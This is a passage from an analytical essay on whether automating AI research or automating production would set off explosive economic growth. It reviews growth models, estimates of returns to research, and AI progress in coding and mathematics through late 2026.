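Before that, AI could make better use of people. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system can advise them and coordinate whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output and that better management could triple the average firm's. Office workers who had lost their jobs would move into manual work, doubling the manual workforce. The three gains multiply to 12, which they round to ten.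 The gain from management looks optimistic, since the best firms may owe much of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by setting their target below the level of the very top firms.

This gain would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. Continued growth would depend on robots that build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it would double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run the factories. They expect this stage to begin later than the acceleration in AI and to move more slowly at first, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years. Eventually the robots would build chip factories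 and power stations, which would speed up AI.

### Starting growth and accounting for it

People who put research first may mean that automated research would start explosive growth, or that research would account for most of that growth. Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose automated research produces AI that can do any job. Firms then use it to multiply both their capital and their workforce by 30, counting AI workers as labour, while total factor productivity doubles. With constant returns to scale, output rises sixtyfold. Because the factors multiply, economists would compare them on a logarithmic scale:

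$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 60} \approx 0.17$$

Productivity accounts for 17 per cent of the growth, and more machines and workers account for the other 83. Research would account for less than 17 if some of the productivity gain came from experience or better management. Yet none of this growth would have started without the research that produced the AI.

AI might also be used first in shops, offices and warehouses, and make the economy much richer. If firms then spent the extra income on research, better technology could account for most of the later growth, even though the growth had not started with research.

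Much of the evidence bears on only one of these claims. Erdil and Barnett give 20 per cent as the share of recent US labour productivity growth that came from formal research, and observe that the US economy spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour. Both figures concern how much research contributes, not which work AI will take over first or whether AI research could speed itself up. Epoch AI's essay also concedes that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. That would be remarkable by modern standards, though perhaps still far below 30 per cent.

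Most writers who put automated research first need to claim only that it starts the growth. In 80,000 Hours' fast scenario, better algorithms matter most at the beginning, and chips, robots and rising productivity take over later. Binder (2026) goes further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that once AI can do people's cognitive work, an automated economy could double its output roughly every year without any more breakthroughs.

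So the two camps could agree about most of the eventual growth and still disagree about how it begins. Erdil and Barnett also reject the research-first account of how growth begins. They doubt that the software loop would run for long without more computing power, and they expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it can take over research.

### Which work AI takes over first

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over routine jobs, including those of retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals, sooner than research jobs. This was partly because abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the fourteen tasks on their list of a medical scientist's work. They expected several waves of job losses, obvious to everyone, before AI transformed science.

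They also had an economic reason. In an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil, Barnett argued that a company such as Anthropic would have little reason to use its computers to run large numbers of AI biologists, because much of the benefit from their discoveries would go to others. Far more money goes to people who organise, make and maintain things. This argument is persuasive for medicine, but AI research is different, because a company that improves its own models can keep much of the benefit.

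Erdil's other argument is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for computers. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software progress to get from an average club player's level to a world champion's. Erdil thinks such a wide gap between people suggests that evolution never optimised humans for chess. Almost everyone can pick up an object, assemble furniture or change a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution optimised these abilities over a long time and that they will be hard for machines to match.

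The paradox fits poorly with the prediction that ordinary work will be automated first, because it implies that machines should master theorem proving before shop work. Erdil and Barnett can reconcile the two only because most research jobs also require handling equipment, managing projects and working with other people. Their own reasoning suggests that research jobs requiring little of this, as in mathematics and parts of AI research, could be automated early.

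*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies the paradox to 19,000 tasks in American jobs. It scores each task on factors such as how much people's performance varies, how much unwritten knowledge the work needs and how much data exists. Management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. These scores are predictions, and they don't fully support either camp, because they rate science as more exposed than most physical work but a good deal of office work as about as exposed as science.

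AI research could be automated early for several reasons. 80,000 Hours points out that it is purely virtual, has clear measures of success and faces no regulatory barriers, whereas in fields such as medicine the law may require people to do certain tasks. AI companies also understand this work better than any other, and they have records of their own code and experiments. They choose where to apply their systems first, so a company's expectation that it will automate its own research may be self-fulfilling.

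Researchers' high pay may also lead companies to automate their work first. An early AI worker that cost $100 an hour to run could profitably replace a researcher who costs $300 an hour, but not a clerk who costs $25. If AI becomes cheap quickly, this pay difference will no longer favour automating researchers first, and 80,000 Hours assumes that a chip able to do a knowledge worker's job would cost only about $2 an hour. The pay argument is therefore strongest for early systems that need a lot of computing power for each task.

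Research also tolerates mistakes better than most work. A surgeon has to avoid errors in every operation, but a researcher can succeed with one excellent idea in a hundred, provided someone can tell which one it is. In Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, an initial run failed but used little more than computer time. Axios reported that employees then told the company's AI model, Claude, to "believe in yourself" and try again. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and improved a bound related to the hypothesis.

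### What had happened by late 2026

AI took over coding early, as AI researchers had expected. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought AI would take over engineering tasks more easily than it would generate ideas. By January 2026, according to Axios, AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its models. Binder noted that by August researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

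AI research involves much more than code, however. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, is the first version of a list of everything that such research involves. O\*NET is the US database of about 1,000 occupations that Erdil and Barnett used for medical scientists. Its entry for computer researchers includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI now considers such descriptions far too broad for tracking AI research, which also weakens Erdil and Barnett's use of O\*NET to judge how soon AI could take over research jobs.

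The new list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. One category is operations, which includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large computer clusters working and making sure that customers can use the finished models. Other tasks depend on judgement, such as deciding whether to try a promising training method at a larger scale.

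Epoch AI gives each task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly does the work |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
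| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The difference between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 matters for a feedback loop because at 4 people still have to supervise, so their number and working hours can limit the pace. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show which of the two ratings applies.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. An average rating also wouldn't show how close the software loop is to starting, because some tasks matter far more than others. For example, AI systems may never need to write the summary memos that human researchers send one another, and they may make progress in ways that don't resemble any current job. The list is more useful for checking big claims, since many of the sixty tasks would remain even if AI wrote every line of code.

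AI has gone well beyond routine work in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in mathematics, and in October it released about 700 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Weeks earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports these events.

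The proofs show that AI can do original research before it can run a shop. This supports the research-first camp, at least for research that needs no laboratory. It is also consistent with Erdil and Barnett's list, because they had counted proving theorems as abstract reasoning and thought current models were well suited to it. But they underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Erdil had already admitted this by 2025, having expected AI to take roughly twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

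Erdil also said that success in mathematics had changed his forecasts little because science needs hundreds of other things too. Automating mathematics alone, he argued, wouldn't produce a flood of new technology. Understanding AI likewise raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI systems could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI also didn't produce the proof alone. Alpöge brought expert judgement to the work, which Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes as an example of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries together.

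The evidence on ordinary work is less dramatic. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge how well AI did more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. More than 17,000 evaluations showed little sign of abrupt surges in performance confined to a few tasks. That fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI would gradually spread across many kinds of work. But the study doesn't measure whether employers use AI, and it leaves out physical tasks.

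AI's ability to do a task has not always saved workers much time. 80,000 Hours cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis finding that the average worker in computer and mathematical occupations saved about 2.5 per cent of their time with AI, though it expects the saving inside AI companies to be larger. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at the organisation tested AI on routine desk work. A browser that could act by itself copied part of an article onto a publishing site but did badly on the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 10 per cent chance of completing the whole task by the end of 2026, and expected it to be very slow even if it succeeded.

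AI companies' revenue is evidence for the opposite view. In 2023 Erdil thought the leading companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By 2025 he found OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion by 2029 believable. He regards revenue as better evidence than mathematics because it shows that customers find AI useful. By that measure, ordinary uses of AI have spread faster than he expected, even if each user has saved only a little time.

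Both predictions have therefore held up in part. AI took over most of the coding at leading companies and proved famous theorems before the broad waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expected first. But the rest of their argument has held up. People still choose problems, supervise the work and run experiments, and the gains in capability on ordinary tasks look broad. Time savings and revenue can't show whether employers have cut jobs, or whether AI will take over most office work before it can do all of a medical scientist's work.

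### Why research may matter more for power than for output

Governments might put research first even if automating ordinary work would add more to output. An AI system that found weaknesses in a rival's computer networks would add almost nothing to national output but could give a country a great deal of power. The same applies to research on weapons, chips and AI itself. Binder notes that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release because the model was so good at hacking. Competition between states could therefore push AI into these fields early, regardless of consumer demand.

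If software alone drove the acceleration, whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms would control it. Davidson and colleagues think this would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their chip industries. If it needed more factories as well, power would spread further, and countries such as China and Saudi Arabia could do well because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly.

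Industrial output is also a source of power. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country with twice its rival's output could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough to dominate militarily. The larger economy would have to use its size to develop better technology, because building more of the same robots would give it more weapons but not more advanced ones. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop human-level AI but still build the largest industrial base.

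## The case that automated production could bring fast growth without new research

Binder claims that an automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. If so, explosive growth does not require new research. A simple growth model shows when the claim would be true. Trammell and Korinek begin their review with AI that can do all the work of production but none of the work of research. They find that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, whereas automating research alone might not.

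### How machines that build machines multiply

If machines could do every job, a shortage of workers would no longer hold output back, and output would be proportional to capital:

$$Y = AK$$

People could still work, but their contribution would shrink towards nothing as machines multiplied. If $K$ is the number of machines, $A$ is the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year, counting its share of the mining, power generation and transport involved. Growth then follows the formula from Farboodi and colleagues' model, with $s$ for the saving rate and $d$ for the share of machines that wears out each year:

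$$g = sA - d$$

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, each able to produce the equivalent of one machine a year. In the first year, people consume 60 machines' worth of output and invest the other 40 in new machines, while 5 old machines wear out. The economy starts the second year with 135 machines and, if the rates of saving and wear stay the same, the third with 182. Output grows by 35 per cent a year and is about twenty times as large after a decade, without any new inventions.

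The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Saving rate | Machine output rate ($A$) | Wear per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 56% | 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.92 | 5% | 18% |
| 40% | 1 | 5% | 35% |
| 20% | 1.75 | 5% | 30% |

The second row comes from a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses that model's 18 per cent as a benchmark for full automation and works out the third row as another way to reach 18 per cent. Latham-Proença knows of no credible estimate of $A$, which would have to cover robots, data centres, power systems, mines and all the machinery needed to reproduce them.

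Erdil and Besiroglu approach the same unknown through the price of an AI worker. In one of their models technology never improves, and investment buys both ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$$s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

With a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000, which is also their estimate of the actual cost. They get that estimate by combining a guess at how much computation the human brain does with the price of AI hardware. In the simpler formula, $15,000 corresponds to an $A$ of about 1.5, three times the figure Korinek and Suh chose.

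The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth in the model would be about 6 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat wear as negligible. If a tenth of the machines and chips wore out each year, growth would be nearer 20 per cent than 30. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers lower growth only slightly.

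### The machines have to exist first

Someone must first invent machines that do all the work, but that research need not be automated and could end before fast growth begins.

Trammell and Korinek argue that rapid improvement in AI isn't essential either. As long as machines that can replace workers are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. In their model, that happens once capital per worker exceeds the price of such a machine multiplied by the ratio of capital's output elasticity to labour's. With elasticities of 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio is two-thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, give about $424,000 per worker. A machine that could do everything a worker does would therefore already be worth building at any price below about $640,000, but nobody knows how to make one.

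Now suppose the first machine costs $2 million. Capital per worker would have to rise to about $1.3 million, roughly three times its present level. If ordinary technological progress raised it by 2 per cent a year, that would take almost 60 years. If technology stood still, capital per worker would level off, perhaps well short of $1.3 million, and the machines would stay too expensive. So automation can require technological progress elsewhere in the economy first, even if growth afterwards needs no more of it.

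Capital may be able to multiply quickly even if machines can't do every job. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, but producing consumer goods and services still requires people. If capital grows by 35 per cent a year and its output elasticity in consumer goods is 0.4, consumption grows by 14 per cent a year. They treat this as a special case, because with a slightly lower elasticity of substitution, the shortage of people would hold consumption back.

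### What better technology adds

Growth is steady when technology is fixed, but it accelerates if $A$ rises, as it does with more data in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on raising $A$ once labour no longer limits output. Until now, making scarce workers more productive has usually been more profitable.

The improvement matters most where machines are initially expensive. In the first row of the table, growth stays at 7.5 per cent while $A$ is 0.5. If $A$ improves by 2 per cent a year, growth passes 30 per cent after about 52 years, or after 21 years if $A$ improves by 5 per cent a year. Growth keeps rising after that, but it would be hyperbolic only if technology improved faster as the economy grew.

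### Land and other things that machines cannot make

So far machines have been the only input. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land for short but which can stand for any natural resource in limited supply. Suppose land has an output elasticity of 0.05 and machines have the other 0.95:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.95}W^{0.05}$$

Here $W$ is the amount of land, which never changes, and $A$ is total factor productivity. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so

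$$g_Y = g_A + 0.95\,g_Y \quad\text{and therefore}\quad g_Y = \frac{g_A}{0.05} = 20\,g_A$$

With full automation, each percentage point of technology growth produces 20 points of output growth. In today's economy, where capital's share is about a third and both workers and land are in fixed supply, it produces about 1.5 points. If TFP grew by 0.8 per cent a year, its recent pace in the United States, long-run growth would be 16 per cent with full automation and 1.2 per cent without it. But if technology stopped improving, long-run growth would be zero in both cases.

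The long run could be a very long way off. If the economy that grew by 35 per cent a year also needs land, with an elasticity of 0.05, and technology stays fixed, output grows by 33 per cent in the first year. Growth falls below 30 per cent after about six years. It is about 24 per cent after 20 years, when output is nearly 150 times its starting level, and 11 per cent after a century. By the formula, growth would stop only when output had multiplied by more than $10^{17}$, but physical limits would matter long before then.

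Energy illustrates those limits. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30 per cent a year would raise it to the rate at which sunlight arrives in little more than 32 years. Better technology could postpone this by producing more with the same energy.

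The formula also assumes that natural resources' share of income would stay at 5 per cent however many machines there were. That figure is an upper estimate of the current share, which Trammell and Korinek note is not rising appreciably, but it is little guide to an economy a thousand times larger. If machines are poor substitutes for land, energy or minerals, the share would rise towards 100 per cent as machines multiplied, and output would hit a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a ceiling will matter in the foreseeable future, partly because rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust and mining them mainly takes energy.

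Whether research is necessary therefore depends on what counts as explosive growth and how long it has to last. Once the machines existed, a few years of growth above 30 per cent would require only that they be cheap and that saving be high. To sustain 30 per cent growth indefinitely with a 5 per cent land share, technology would have to improve by about 1.5 per cent a year. For growth to keep accelerating, technology would have to keep improving even if land were unlimited, and improve ever faster if land were limited. Formal research need not supply all of this improvement, because TFP has other sources. An annual gain of 1.5 per cent is about twice the recent American rate but far less than the 18 per cent that growth accounting would require if AI did not expand the workforce.

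### Whether people would save enough

The number of machines can grow only if people consume less than they produce. In the example with 100 machines, a saving rate of 10 per cent instead of 40 would cut growth from 35 per cent to 5. Economists disagree about how automation would affect saving. Higher returns give people a reason to save more, but they also make people richer in future, which is a reason to spend more now.

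Trammell and Korinek argue that saving could not fall fast enough to prevent acceleration if $A$ kept rising. Their argument uses a standard equation for how a household spreads its spending over time. In Korinek and Suh's version, consumption grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{A - d - \rho}{\eta}$$

The numerator is the return on a machine after wear, minus $\rho$ (rho), which measures impatience. The denominator, $\eta$ (eta), measures how much people dislike having less now and more later. Korinek and Suh set $A$ at 0.5, wear at 0.10, impatience at 0.04 and $\eta$ at 2, which gives growth of 18 per cent and saving of 56 per cent of output. If $A$ doubled, growth would rise to 43 per cent and saving would fall to 53 per cent. Saving would stay above half of output however high $A$ went, or above a quarter if $\eta$ were 4.

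The exception is a society in which $\eta$ keeps rising as people get richer, making them ever less willing to give up consumption today for more tomorrow. Otherwise the result about acceleration holds, but preferences can still determine whether growth is explosive at any particular time. With $A$ fixed at 0.5 and $\eta$ at 4, for example, growth would be only 9 per cent.

The equation also describes a household that plans indefinitely, whereas real people save for retirement and then spend their savings. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models overlapping generations, in which the young save out of their wages. If smart machines lower those wages, the young have less to save, and investment can fall even though returns are higher. Trammell and Korinek, however, cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than those who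 live mainly on capital. In that case, moving income from workers to owners would raise saving. The outcome depends on whether the owners are mostly retired people drawing down their wealth or rich families and firms adding to it.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, separate the technical question of whether machines can copy themselves from the financial question of who pays for the copies. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and AI workers are enough to fund further automation. Suppose this income is 60 per cent of output and its owners save 40 per cent of it, which is 24 per cent of output. If further automation costs 30 per cent of output, workers have to save the remaining 6 per cent. Once the owners' income reaches 75 per cent of output, they can fund all of the automation at the same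 saving rate. Automation that advances faster than the owners' ability to fund it could cut wages, and so reduce the workers' saving it still relies on. Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it slightly reduces output, provided it moves enough income to the owners.

In one scenario in Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026), growth reaches 11.7 per cent a year by 2045 if households choose the saving rate that is best for them, but only 2.2 per cent if saving stays at 23 per cent of GDP, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. El Financiero's *La factura anticipada* (2026) describes the scenario as one without technological change, while EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that both cases follow the same technology path. Both descriptions can be true if machines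 take over more tasks in both cases without any other technical progress. Either way, the cases differ in how much capital people accumulate.

Saving rises in the first run mainly because capital's share of income rises. Households reinvest about the same fraction of their capital income as they do now, so total saving climbs above 50 per cent of GDP even though people are no thriftier. The simple formula gives almost the same combination of growth and saving. With wear of 5 per cent a year, growth of 2.2 per cent at a saving rate of 23 per cent implies an $A$ of about 0.31. Growth of 11.7 per cent would then require a saving rate of about 53 per cent.

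Fernández-Villaverde's results are consistent with Trammell and Korinek's. The 11.7 per cent run also lets households choose how much to save, and they save heavily, as the standard equation predicts. The 2.2 per cent run shows what would happen if something prevented them from doing so. But even the faster run falls well short of explosive growth, and it requires far more saving than today. Raising US national saving from 23 to 50 per cent of GDP would take nearly $9 trillion a year more, and although one country could borrow some of that abroad, the world as a whole could not. By comparison, five large American technology companies are set to invest about $780 billion in 2026, or 2.4 per cent of US GDP, according to El Financiero.

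Politics could also hinder this growth. EconoTimes reports that in the model, households with no savings suffer a loss equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. Temporarily keeping their consumption on its previous trend would cost up to a fifth of GDP, and the taxes to pay for it might reduce what owners invest.

If investors expected such a boom, long-term interest rates should already have risen. In the model, news of the coming automation leaves short-term rates unchanged, because the existing stock of machines has not changed. But the ten-year rate after inflation jumps by 4 to 8.5 percentage points, and the thirty-year rate by 14 to 28. Between March and October 2026, actual American rates rose less at longer maturities, by 1.57 points at two years, 0.74 at ten and 0.42 at thirty. Bond investors evidently did not expect the model's boom, though they could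 be wrong.

Saving also has to turn into investment, and firms will build machines only if they expect to sell what the machines make. This is one of five assumptions that Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think must all hold for growth to reach double digits. Another is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. The examples with fixed technology show that growth models can produce fast growth without that assumption. The models still require the first of the five, fast automation across the whole economy, which Moll and Imas doubt will happen soon. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

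## How much automation of research and production a growth explosion would take

Besides an economy with fully automated production, Trammell and Korinek model one in which AI does all the research but production still depends on people. They use it to test whether automating research is sufficient for explosive growth.

### Automating research and nothing else

In this model, people and machines are poor substitutes in production, so output depends on the size of the workforce and the level of technology. As long as people do the research, research effort can grow only about as fast as the population. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the returns to research, $r$, are one third, technology improves by a third of a per cent a year.

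Once AI does the research, effort can grow as fast as the economy, because firms can spend part of their output on AI researchers. A third of a per cent more output pays for a third of a per cent more research, which adds a ninth of a per cent to technology, and so on:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{27} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Long-run growth in output per person therefore rises from a third of population growth to a half. For other values of $r$ below one, it rises from $r$ to $r/(1-r)$ times population growth. The gain is small when $r$ is one third, but it increases as $r$ approaches one, and at 0.9 growth would rise from 0.9 to 9 times population growth. If $r$ is above one, the sum has no limit, and growth accelerates even if the population stays the same.

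The modest result describes the long run, but a burst of faster growth could come first. By one estimate, the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. If that pace continued for five more years, using a tenth of the capacity to run virtual researchers would multiply total research effort by about seven. With $r$ at one third, that would eventually almost double the level of technology, a gain that would take the United States nearly 90 years at its recent rate of TFP growth.

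The burst would fade once the industry ran short of people to build chips. Trammell and Korinek point out that the burst might still have a permanent effect if the extra research produced machines that could automate production too.

### Why AI researchers might face better returns

The figure of one third comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured research done by people. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why automated research might do better.

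People have separate brains and exchange thoughts slowly, whereas a developer could put extra resources into one larger, well-connected AI system. Estimates of AI's returns based on human research may therefore be too low, just as an estimate of the benefits of a larger population would be if it assumed that everyone lived on a separate farmstead, with no cities or laboratories. A large system might also consider more existing ideas at once than a person can, and so find useful combinations that people miss.

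Researchers also differ in ability. As research has employed a larger share of the population, the average researcher has become less able, according to Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu. An AI company could avoid this by running more copies of its best model. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that without the decline in ability, $r$ would be about 0.6. Automating research would then raise growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. This gain is much larger, but growth still would not keep accelerating.

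Automated research might also raise growth less than expected. If technology depends on learning by doing, even a huge number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of the information that comes from making and using things. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so adding researchers might never push growth past a certain ceiling.

Commercial incentives could also limit growth. A firm that invents a better process profits from it only until a rival invents a better one. If inventions came ever faster, these periods of profit would shrink towards nothing, and firms would have little reason to pay for research. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which inventions need two stages of development and AI speeds up only one of them. Firms then profit for a shorter time from success in the other stage, so they invest less in it and growth falls.

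### Returns to research differ between fields

An economy-wide figure for $r$ hides large differences between fields, and two of the most unusual fields, chips and software, are inputs to AI. The 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* covers several fields, and dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives $r$ for each. American TFP grew by about 1.5 per cent a year and research effort by about 5 per cent, so $r$ was about 0.3. The number of transistors per chip grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, so $r$ was 5.

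Bloom and colleagues also found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but that increase is spread over about twenty doublings. Each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before, whereas each doubling of TFP needs almost nine times as many as the last. Research effort in chips has risen so much because demand for better chips made it worth paying for.

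The newest estimate for software comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Each year, the computing needed to run AI at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of nearly 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07. The table compares this with other estimates, including those that Tadepalli collected. Every range for software except the one for language models runs from below one to above it.

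| Field | Measure of progress | Estimated $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, soybeans and wheat | Yields | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Whole US economy | TFP | About 0.3 |
| Large American firms | Sales, market value or employment | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer chess | Software efficiency | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) |
| Running AI models | Software efficiency | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |
| Computer vision | Software efficiency | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
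| Language models | Software efficiency | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Chips | Transistor density | 5 |

The figures for firms probably overstate how productive research is, because a firm can increase its sales by taking customers from rivals, which adds nothing to technology as a whole.

### How the loops combine

A single $r$ for the whole economy can't show what happens when AI improves the software and chips it runs on. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2025) starts from the popular claim that automating AI research would be enough to set off a growth explosion. The version published a year later, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, restates that claim as a condition economists can check.

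The model economy of Davidson and colleagues produces goods and services and carries out three kinds of research: into AI software, into chips and into technology in general. It also invests part of its output in machines and computers. AI does some share $f$ of the tasks in production and in each kind of research, and people do the rest. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if

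$$f_Y + f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H + \frac{f_A\,r_A}{0.6} > 1$$

The letters $Y$, $S$, $H$ and $A$ stand for production, software research, chip (hardware) research and general research.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose that AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Better software, better chips and more spending on chips can each raise it further, so the condition depends on how much the first increase improves software and chips and raises spending on chips.

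If AI does half the tasks in software research, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by half a per cent, which eventually improves software by $0.5 \times r_S$ per cent. Chip research works in the same way. These two terms make up a technological feedback loop, in which AI improves AI even if the economy gets no richer.

The other two terms form an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and part of that output buys more computers. Labour has an output elasticity of 0.6, so 1 per cent more AI labour directly raises output by $0.6 f_Y$ per cent. It also raises TFP through general research, which raises output by a further $f_A r_A$ per cent. Higher output also adds to ordinary capital, which magnifies both effects. Capital has an output elasticity of 0.4, so the final effect is the initial one divided by $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Production therefore contributes $f_Y$ and general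 research contributes $f_A r_A/0.6$.

Growth accelerates if the four terms add up to more than one, because each increase in AI labour then causes a larger increase. If the sum is less than one, the increases shrink from round to round.

### What it takes to reach the threshold

Davidson and colleagues set $r$ at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. Dividing the last figure by 0.6 gives 0.53. These are the weights on each share of automation:

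| Activity | Weight | What happens if AI automates this activity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | Full automation only just reaches the threshold |
| Software research | 1 | Full automation only just reaches the threshold |
| Chip research | 5 | Growth accelerates once AI does more than 20% of tasks |
| General research | 0.53 | Even full automation falls short |

Automating general research alone is not enough, for much the same reason as in Trammell and Korinek's model: new ideas become harder to find faster than the richer economy can pay for more research. Software research is borderline. If AI did every task in it and no others, growth would neither slow nor accelerate, so a small error in $r$ could change the result.

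The four weights add up to 7.53. If AI automated the same share of every activity, growth would therefore accelerate once that share passed $1/7.53$, or about 13 per cent.

Shares below the threshold would still matter. At 10 per cent automation everywhere, the sum is 0.753, so an initial rise of 1 per cent in AI labour leads to a further 0.753 per cent, then 0.567, and so on, totalling about 4 per cent. Because the total climbs steeply near the threshold, the first few percentage points of automation add much less to it than the last few. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the share of automation needed to double long-run growth at 8 per cent, which is more than halfway to the threshold.

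The shorter account also describes automating a chip research task as about ten times as effective as automating a production task, but the weights in the paper imply five times. A factor of ten is closer to the ratio between chip research and general research.

Production loses its borderline position once the economy needs something that investment can't supply, such as land. Suppose this fixed factor has an output elasticity of 0.1, which leaves 0.54 for labour and 0.36 for capital. Full automation of production then contributes

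$$\frac{0.54}{1 - 0.36} \approx 0.84$$

An economy that automated all its production and none of its research would no longer accelerate. To accelerate, it would also need to automate about 16 per cent of software research, 31 per cent of general research or just over 3 per cent of chip research. In the model, any fixed factor of this kind makes some automation of research necessary for acceleration.

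The result is closely related to Erdil and Besiroglu's condition that returns to physical inputs plus returns to research must exceed one. If AI did all the work in production and general research, and software and chips did not improve, the two conditions would be identical. Davidson and colleagues add progress in software and chips and allow for an economy in which people still do most of the work.

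### How soon growth might take off

Growth accelerates once the threshold is passed, but it could do so very slowly at first. To estimate how long this would take to produce a singularity, which they define as output reaching infinity, Davidson and colleagues simulated the model and recorded when it happened.

| Tasks that AI automates | Sum of the four terms | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
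| 15% of every activity | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% of every activity | 1.51 | 9 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 |

The paper's main text gives the first two dates the wrong way round, which would mean that more automation delayed the explosion.

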